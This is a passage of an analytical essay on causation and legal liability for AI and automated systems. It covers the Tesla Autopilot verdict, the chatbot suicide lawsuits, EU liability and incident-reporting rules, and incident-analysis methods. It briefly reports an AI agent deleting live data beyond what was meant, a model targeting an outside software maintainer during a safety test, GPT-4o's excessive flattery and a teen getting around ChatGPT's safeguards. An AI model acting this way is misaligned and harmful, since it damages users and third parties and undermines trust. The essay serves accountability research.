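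A restatement is not binding, however. In *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, Robertson (2009) disagrees with the Third Restatement's treatment of causation on three points and insists that a description of case law be grounded in actual legal practice. Courts still use "substantial factor", and they apply it well beyond cases of overdetermination. Under a *Special Verdict Form* from a suit over Walter Huang's death in a Tesla Model X, for example, jurors first decide whether the car failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected and, if it did, whether its design was a substantial factor in causing the death. A verdict form like this is the nearest thing a trial has to a list of variables, and the lawyers argue over it before the jurors see it.

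### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these doctrines to a system that shared control with a person. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee sped up to 62 by pressing the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing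 beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two claims before trial, according to the defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*. McGee was not a defendant at the trial. The claimants had sued him separately and settled, Fortune (2025) reported.

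Both sides accepted that the crash could have been avoided or made less severe if McGee had been watching the road, so neither seriously disputed that his inattention was a cause. They disagreed about whether anything on Tesla's side was also a cause. The replies in the last column come from Tesla's post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025).

| Change to what happened | Claimants | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot refuses to run on roads it was not designed for | McGee would probably have paid more attention | He knew the road and would have driven just as recklessly |
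| The car monitors the driver's attention better, for example with a camera | He would have been readier to react | His hands were on the wheel for the last twenty seconds, and the rest is speculation |
| The car brakes or sounds an alarm for objects outside its lane | It had detected the Tahoe in time to stop, slow down or warn him | No car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash |
| McGee watches the road | His lapse was a foreseeable result of the design | He alone caused the crash |

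Tesla's best-supported reply is about braking, because it had tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and found that none would have avoided the collision. But those tests have no bearing on the first row, because a car that blocks Autopilot on a country road doesn't need to recognise a parked Tahoe there.

The first row is weak for a different reason, because it depends on what McGee would have done. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention, and he often got it back by stopping, putting the car in park and setting off again. One of the claimants' experts proposed a week's suspension after three such lockouts. Under that rule, McGee might well have had no Autopilot on the night of the crash. But the claimants' other expert conceded that any opinion on whether he would then have left the phone on the floor would be speculative. Bloom let the claim go to the jury anyway.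 The claimants had to offer evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor, but they did not have to rule out that McGee would have reached for the phone regardless.

Under that standard, the judge must find for the defendant if the probability that he caused the harm is 50% or less. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is an average and has no such cut-off. Joe, the farmer with the insecticide in their example, bears a third of the blame for his neighbour's cold, but he would pay nothing under the Florida rule.

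The two sides also compared that night's drive with different alternatives. Tesla stressed that McGee had driven the road dozens of times and had braked for the stop sign himself each time. The dropped phone stands out when the drive is compared with his earlier ones, while the design stands out when it is compared with the same drive in a car that restricted Autopilot to motorways. These are two of Mackie's causal fields, and each answer can be true within its own field.

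Florida law narrows the claimants' choice of alternatives. Jurors compare the car with a reasonable alternative design under one of the state's two tests for a design defect, and with what an ordinary consumer would expect under the other. A statute requires them to judge the design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the car. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, argues that none of the three missing features was customary in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. The claimants had argued before the brief that Cadillac's Super Cruise was already confined to suitable roads. The Chamber's argument looks weak for that restriction, since a feature can be uncommon and still be feasible.

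The warning claim depended on how specifically the warning was described. McGee had never read the owner's manual, so a better paragraph in it would have changed nothing, and Tesla cited Florida cases in which not reading the manual was enough to defeat such a claim. But an alarm that sounded when the car detected the end of the road could have alerted him without his having read anything. The jurors seem to have had something like this alarm in mind. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that they faulted the technology for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending.

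### Two thirds to a man who was not on trial

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $42.6 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Reuters (2025) noted that McGee will not pay his share because he was not a defendant.

Florida jurors can therefore assign fault to someone who is absent, and the list of candidates on the verdict form matters a great deal. Each percentage point of fault assigned to McGee reduced what Tesla owed by $1.29 million, and the claimants lost that money except for whatever he had paid them in the settlement. The structure of the case alone cannot have determined the split. If the crash needed both McGee's lapse and a defect in the car, the Shapley value would give each party half. Tesla argued that McGee's share should have been much closer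 to 100%, and the rules of causation don't fix the figure at 67% or at 90%.

The split could also affect the punitive damages. Tesla says Florida caps them at three times the compensation it owes after McGee's share is deducted, which would make the limit about $128 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

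Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. The latest entry on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page is the Chamber's brief of 9 July.

Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and was himself on the claimants' side, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders. The two crashes differ in other ways, so the comparison proves little, but jurors may be more willing to treat a driver's lapse as the only cause when the driver's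 own side is seeking damages.

### When the last act is the victim's own

The question of superseding cause is hardest in suits over chatbots, because the last act before the harm is the victim's. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the cause was the design of the company's companion chatbots, which she said were meant to seem human and hold children's attention without adequate protection. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product.

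In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations, and she declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Garcia could therefore ask what would have happened if the app had checked ages or behaved less like a person, but she could not treat a single reply as the defect. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury answered that question.

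*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in a California court in August 2025, also rests on design. They alleged that OpenAI had built ChatGPT to foster dependence and had cut short its safety testing. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and made two separate arguments. The first was that their son had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, which bears on whether he would have died anyway. The second was that he had misused the product by breaking its terms and getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse argument bears on whose conduct the jury should vary, as Tesla's argument about McGee did. If a teenager in distress is a foreseeable user, a ban in the terms of use should not be enough to make the design a background condition. The case was then still at the pleading stage,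 with no finding on either argument.

### Presuming the link

Claimants in all these cases have to prove how a complicated system would have behaved if its maker had built it differently. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not.

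The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume some of these in certain circumstances:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
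- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They change who must prove the causal model's equations, but not which variables it contains. For example, a developer that says its AI model would have deleted the records anyway has to prove it.

Under another provision, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party also helped cause the harm, although the manufacturer may later seek a contribution from that party. Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million under this rule, even with the same finding about what caused the crash.

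The firm with the deleted database would get nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. The firm would have to rely on its contracts and national law.

The United States has no federal counterpart. Members of Congress have circulated a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It had one Republican backer and had not become law when Transformer described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a rule would fit the case of the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 targeted during the UK AI Security Institute's test, because the maintainer had no connection to the developer or the tester. It fits the database case less well, because the firm chose to run the agent and so is hardly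 a third party. A court would also have to decide whether the deletion was unintended, given that the user requested a deletion but the agent deleted the wrong thing.

### What counts as the product?

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Tesla relied on this when it argued that its handling of crash data was irrelevant because the case concerned the car, not the company's conduct. For an AI agent, strict liability removes much of the argument about what the developer knew or how hard it tried. The claimant must still prove causation, and deciding what counts as part of the product becomes as important as the choice of background conditions was before.

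| What counts as the product | Possible defect | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | It acts on unclear requests without asking | Production access, missing gate, request |
| The agent software as sold | It also runs without a gate by default | Access that the deployer granted, request |
| The whole system as the firm set it up | Any of these, including the access | The request |

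A developer would prefer the first row if its AI model asks when it should, and a deployer would prefer that row if the model does not. In the third row, the deployer may count as the manufacturer, because the directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer. An update that substantially modifies an AI system also makes it a new product, so a system first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules through such an update in 2027. Lawyers will argue over which updates were substantial.

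Vicarious liability would avoid the question of where the product ends. An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing to contribute to them. If courts treated an agent like an employee, the deployer would be liable for the deletion with or without a gate. Courts would still need a standard for what the agent did wrong, though, and for an unclear request that again means deciding whether the agent should have asked for clarification.

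The directive also helps victims by allowing both the maker of a defective component and the maker of the whole product to be held liable for the full loss. An injured person therefore does not need to know where the component ends and the rest of the product begins. The companies still have to divide the cost among themselves, so they will need to agree on whether the gate was missing from the AI model, the software around it or the deployer's own system.

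## What should an incident report state so that its verdict can be checked?

The companies behind a failed system will argue about where one product ends and the next begins, and each can present its answer as a plain account of what went wrong. An incident report can't stop them from choosing the variables that suit them. But if investigators publish the variables they chose, someone else can change one and see whether the verdict changes.

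Halpern and Hitchcock think the best way to criticise a choice of variables is to show that it leads to equations that are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete about what interventions would do. A critic needs a fair amount of detail to do that. An investigator could supply it in six steps:

1. State the outcome and the alternative to it. Here, the firm lost its customer records rather than keeping them. Adding "at 14:03" would also make a cause of the phone call that delayed the request.
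2. List the candidate causes and the values each could have taken. "Reviewed or not" needs splitting if a glance and a careful look would have had different results.
3. List what was held fixed, with a reason for each item. "Nobody could have changed it" is a very different reason from "our contract covers only the software" or "we didn't look".
4. Name any norm used to rank or discard causes, with its source and date.
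5. Rerun the verdict under rival models, including one from each party that might have to pay.
6. Say which findings survived, which changed, and which the rival models could not test.

McDonald gives three conditions for an accurate model: its variables must meet the usual requirements, its starting values must be the ones that actually occurred, and the dependences it describes must hold. Outsiders can check all three conditions with good logs and a copy of the system, but only if they know which possibilities the investigator treated as open, which is why the third step matters.

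The reruns should change some conditions together as well as one at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. It later suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination.

Halpern and Hitchcock also offer a rule of thumb for choosing which rival models to run. They suspect that adding a variable doesn't change the verdict if the variable only fills in a step on an existing route from cause to outcome, but can change it if the variable adds a new route. In the race between two agents, the variable for whether the second command deletes anything added a new route from the first command to the loss.

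### Four models of the deleted database

Suppose the developer, the deployer, the user and a regulator each submit a model of the original loss. The regulator expects users to write vague requests, so it takes the request as given. Its inspection form has a single entry, S, for an unsafe set-up, which means the agent had production access and no gate.

| Model | Taken as given | Equations | Causes it can name | Party it cannot name |
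|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | The AI model acts without asking | A = R; L = A and P and not G | Request, command, access, missing gate | Developer |
| Deployer's | Access and missing gate | A = R and M; L = A | Request, AI model's readiness to act, command | Deployer |
| User's | Vague request | A = M; L = A and P and not G | AI model's readiness to act, command, access, missing gate | User |
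| Regulator's | Vague request | A = M; L = A and S | AI model's readiness to act, command, unsafe set-up | User |

All four parties use the equations of the original six-variable model, with some values filled in. They therefore predict the same result for every experiment that more than one of them can describe. All four predict that the data survive if something blocks the command, and the developer and the deployer both predict that the data survive if the user names the database. An investigator could print the shared equations once and list the values each party filled in underneath.

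A report shouldn't rank causes by how many of the causal models include them, because those totals depend on who submitted a model. The command appears in all four, the AI model's readiness to act in three, and the request in two. If the developer's insurer submitted a copy of the developer's causal model, the readiness to act would drop from three models in four to three in five without any new evidence. The command ranks first only because no party gains by leaving it out, and identifying it as a cause doesn't settle who should have prevented it.

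### Pooling the variables

The investigator could instead put every variable that anybody listed into one model. S must be left out because it isn't distinct from the access and the gate. The set-up cannot be unsafe in this sense if the agent has no access. That leaves the original model, in which all five conditions are but-for causes. The model again includes the conduct of the developer, the deployer and the user, because in each case somebody else listed it.

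The pooled model doesn't rank them, and more runs would only confirm the tie. If the investigator wants to put the missing gate first, they have to justify that with a norm, such as a security rule that the deployer broke. Readers can then challenge the rule without redoing the engineering analysis.

Pooling the four parties' models also can't add anyone they all left out. None of the models includes the manager whose deadline led the deployer to skip the gate, or the regulator, which might have required gates. The investigator should therefore ask people who have nothing at stake to suggest variables, and publish the rejected suggestions.

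### What reporting schemes ask about causes

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms. Each entry lists an alleged developer, an alleged deployer and the parties harmed. These categories provide a partial list of candidates for blame, but a user who typed a vague request would not obviously fit any of them.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 reporting criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory. The framework includes a taxonomy of possible links between an AI system and an incident, but Perset and colleagues say that extra guidelines may still help countries collect information about causes from people with privileged access. The OECD defines an AI incident as one where the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly.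 Both the developer's training and the deployer's set-up could therefore bring the loss within the definition, but the definition doesn't settle how they compare.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident databases do not systematically record what investigators need to identify causes. Reporting is voluntary, so the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Anyone carrying out the fifth step needs such records.

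Ezell and colleagues also sort causes into three groups. In the deleted database, the developer's training of the model would be a system factor, the vague request and the excessive access would be contextual factors, and choosing the wrong database would be a cognitive error. The missing gate is harder to classify, because it is a system factor if it belongs in the software around the AI model and a contextual factor if it belongs to the firm's own set-up. They accept that the distinction is not always clear, and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix. That is sensible for repairs, but a reader looking for someone to blame may take "system factor" to mean "the developer's fault".

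### The causal link in EU law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act makes a causal judgement part of the duty to report for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider, which has the most to lose, therefore makes the first causal finding.

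The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test for causation. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

The deleted database might not qualify for a report, since a general office agent is not obviously high-risk, but it shows how the test would work. The phrase "in its concrete form" means describing the harm in detail, which can add causes but never removes a single event from the list. A malfunction that only made a loss happen sooner could count as a cause, which suits an early-warning system. Overdetermination is a bigger problem, because if two agents delete the records at the same moment, neither command passes the test. Under a literal reading of the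 draft, both providers could conclude that they had nothing to report.

The Commission also excludes incidents that are due to users' unexpected errors. Its definition of a causal link therefore depends on a normative judgment about which errors a provider should expect. A developer could remove its system from the list of causes by calling vague requests unexpected, though it could hardly do so honestly if it had already seen thousands of them.

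The Act does more to protect evidence. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance applies this to changes in software, settings and log files, all of which an outsider would need for a rerun.

Article 55 imposes a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice specifies what they should report, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the contents, including the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". That analysis describes the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. The vague request and the developer's training would easily fit there. Production access did not help generate the command,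 so it would more naturally appear in the chain of events, if the provider knew about it at all.

The two duties started at different times. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, did not delay them. Under the amended Article 113, most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 73 seems to have little to apply to.

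Even the reporting duty for general-purpose models may not cover incidents involving unreleased models, because it begins when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that July reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

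The reports may also go to different authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive those providers' serious-incident reports. If one company made the model and another built the system, the AI Office and a national authority could receive separate accounts that treat different factors as background conditions.

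### Investigating without a root cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks it is a mistake to look for a root cause at all. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she presents STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when people, organisations and machines fail to keep a system within certain limits, which is possible even if every component works as designed. Leveson criticises explaining accidents as chains of events, because the investigator largely chooses where the chain starts and which link to call the root cause. Ezell and colleagues draw on her work but still explain incidents as chains of events.

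CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is an accident analysis method built on STAMP. The investigator identifies the limits that should have prevented the loss, then diagrams who controlled what and what feedback they received. For each controller, the investigator asks why its actions made sense at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommends changes.

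For the deleted database, an investigator might find something like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Mistaken assumption | Feedback that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Identify the database | There was only one old database | A list of the databases that matched the request |
| Agent | Delete only what the user meant | The customer records were the old database | A label marking the records as live |
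| Deployer | Protect live data | The AI model would ask | A trial with vague requests |
| Developer | Train the AI model to handle unclear requests | Deployers would install gates | Information about customers' set-ups |

The last column contains candidate causes that none of the four parties had listed. CAST investigators would probably include the manager's deadline too, because they ask what pressures people were under. Leveson also argues that people who fear blame hide information, and that investigators who have found a culprit tend to stop looking.

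CAST still involves a choice of variables, though. Someone decides whom to put in the diagram, and the investigation can't conclude that a regulator exercised too little control if the diagram leaves that regulator out. The responsibilities in the second column are norms, and the developer might well dispute those assigned to it. A CAST investigator would therefore still need to publish most of the six items.

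Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the approach to three AI systems, based on linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative language model. They used STPA, a companion method to CAST that looks for hazards before an accident, and found that its main concepts and steps worked for these systems with a few adaptations. This is good evidence that analysts can draw such diagrams for AI systems, but weaker evidence for CAST, because there was no accident to explain and no rival investigation to compare the analysis with.

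Someone who has lost a relative or a business wants more than a diagram of missing feedback. Courts have to order a particular party to pay, and saying "the system failed" can let everybody avoid paying. Rismani and colleagues partly address this by arguing that their method traces accountability from a harm to the people who could reduce it. But the party best able to prevent another loss may not be the one that should pay for the loss that occurred. Even if the firm could prevent a repeat by installing a gate, the developer might still owe it compensation for breaking a promise that the AI model would ask.

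### Does every party get an excuse?

A report with several models is open to a similar complaint, because each party can quote the model that leaves it out. Publishing only one model would still give one party that excuse, and would also hide the condition the excuse depends on. If the report includes all four models, a deployer that quotes the model that leaves it out can expect someone to point out that this model takes the missing gate as given.

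Another reply is that prevention and blame are different questions. A firm that wants to avoid another loss benefits from a long list of causes, since it can pick the cheapest fix or combine several. Ranking the causes matters much more to a court, which has its own rules about what to compare and whose duty counts. American law separates the two questions after transport accidents. In a civil suit for damages, lawyers may use the factual reports of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators, but not the Board's accident report, which contains its finding of probable cause.

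AI incident reporting does not fully separate early warning from accountability. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems gives both as aims, though the Commission also says, according to act legal, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A provider that expects a regulator or claimant to use its root cause analysis against it has good reason to submit the narrowest causal model it can defend. The Commission could weaken that incentive by asking providers for the logs, equations and results of any reruns, and by having an independent investigator choose the models and publish the reasons for each choice.
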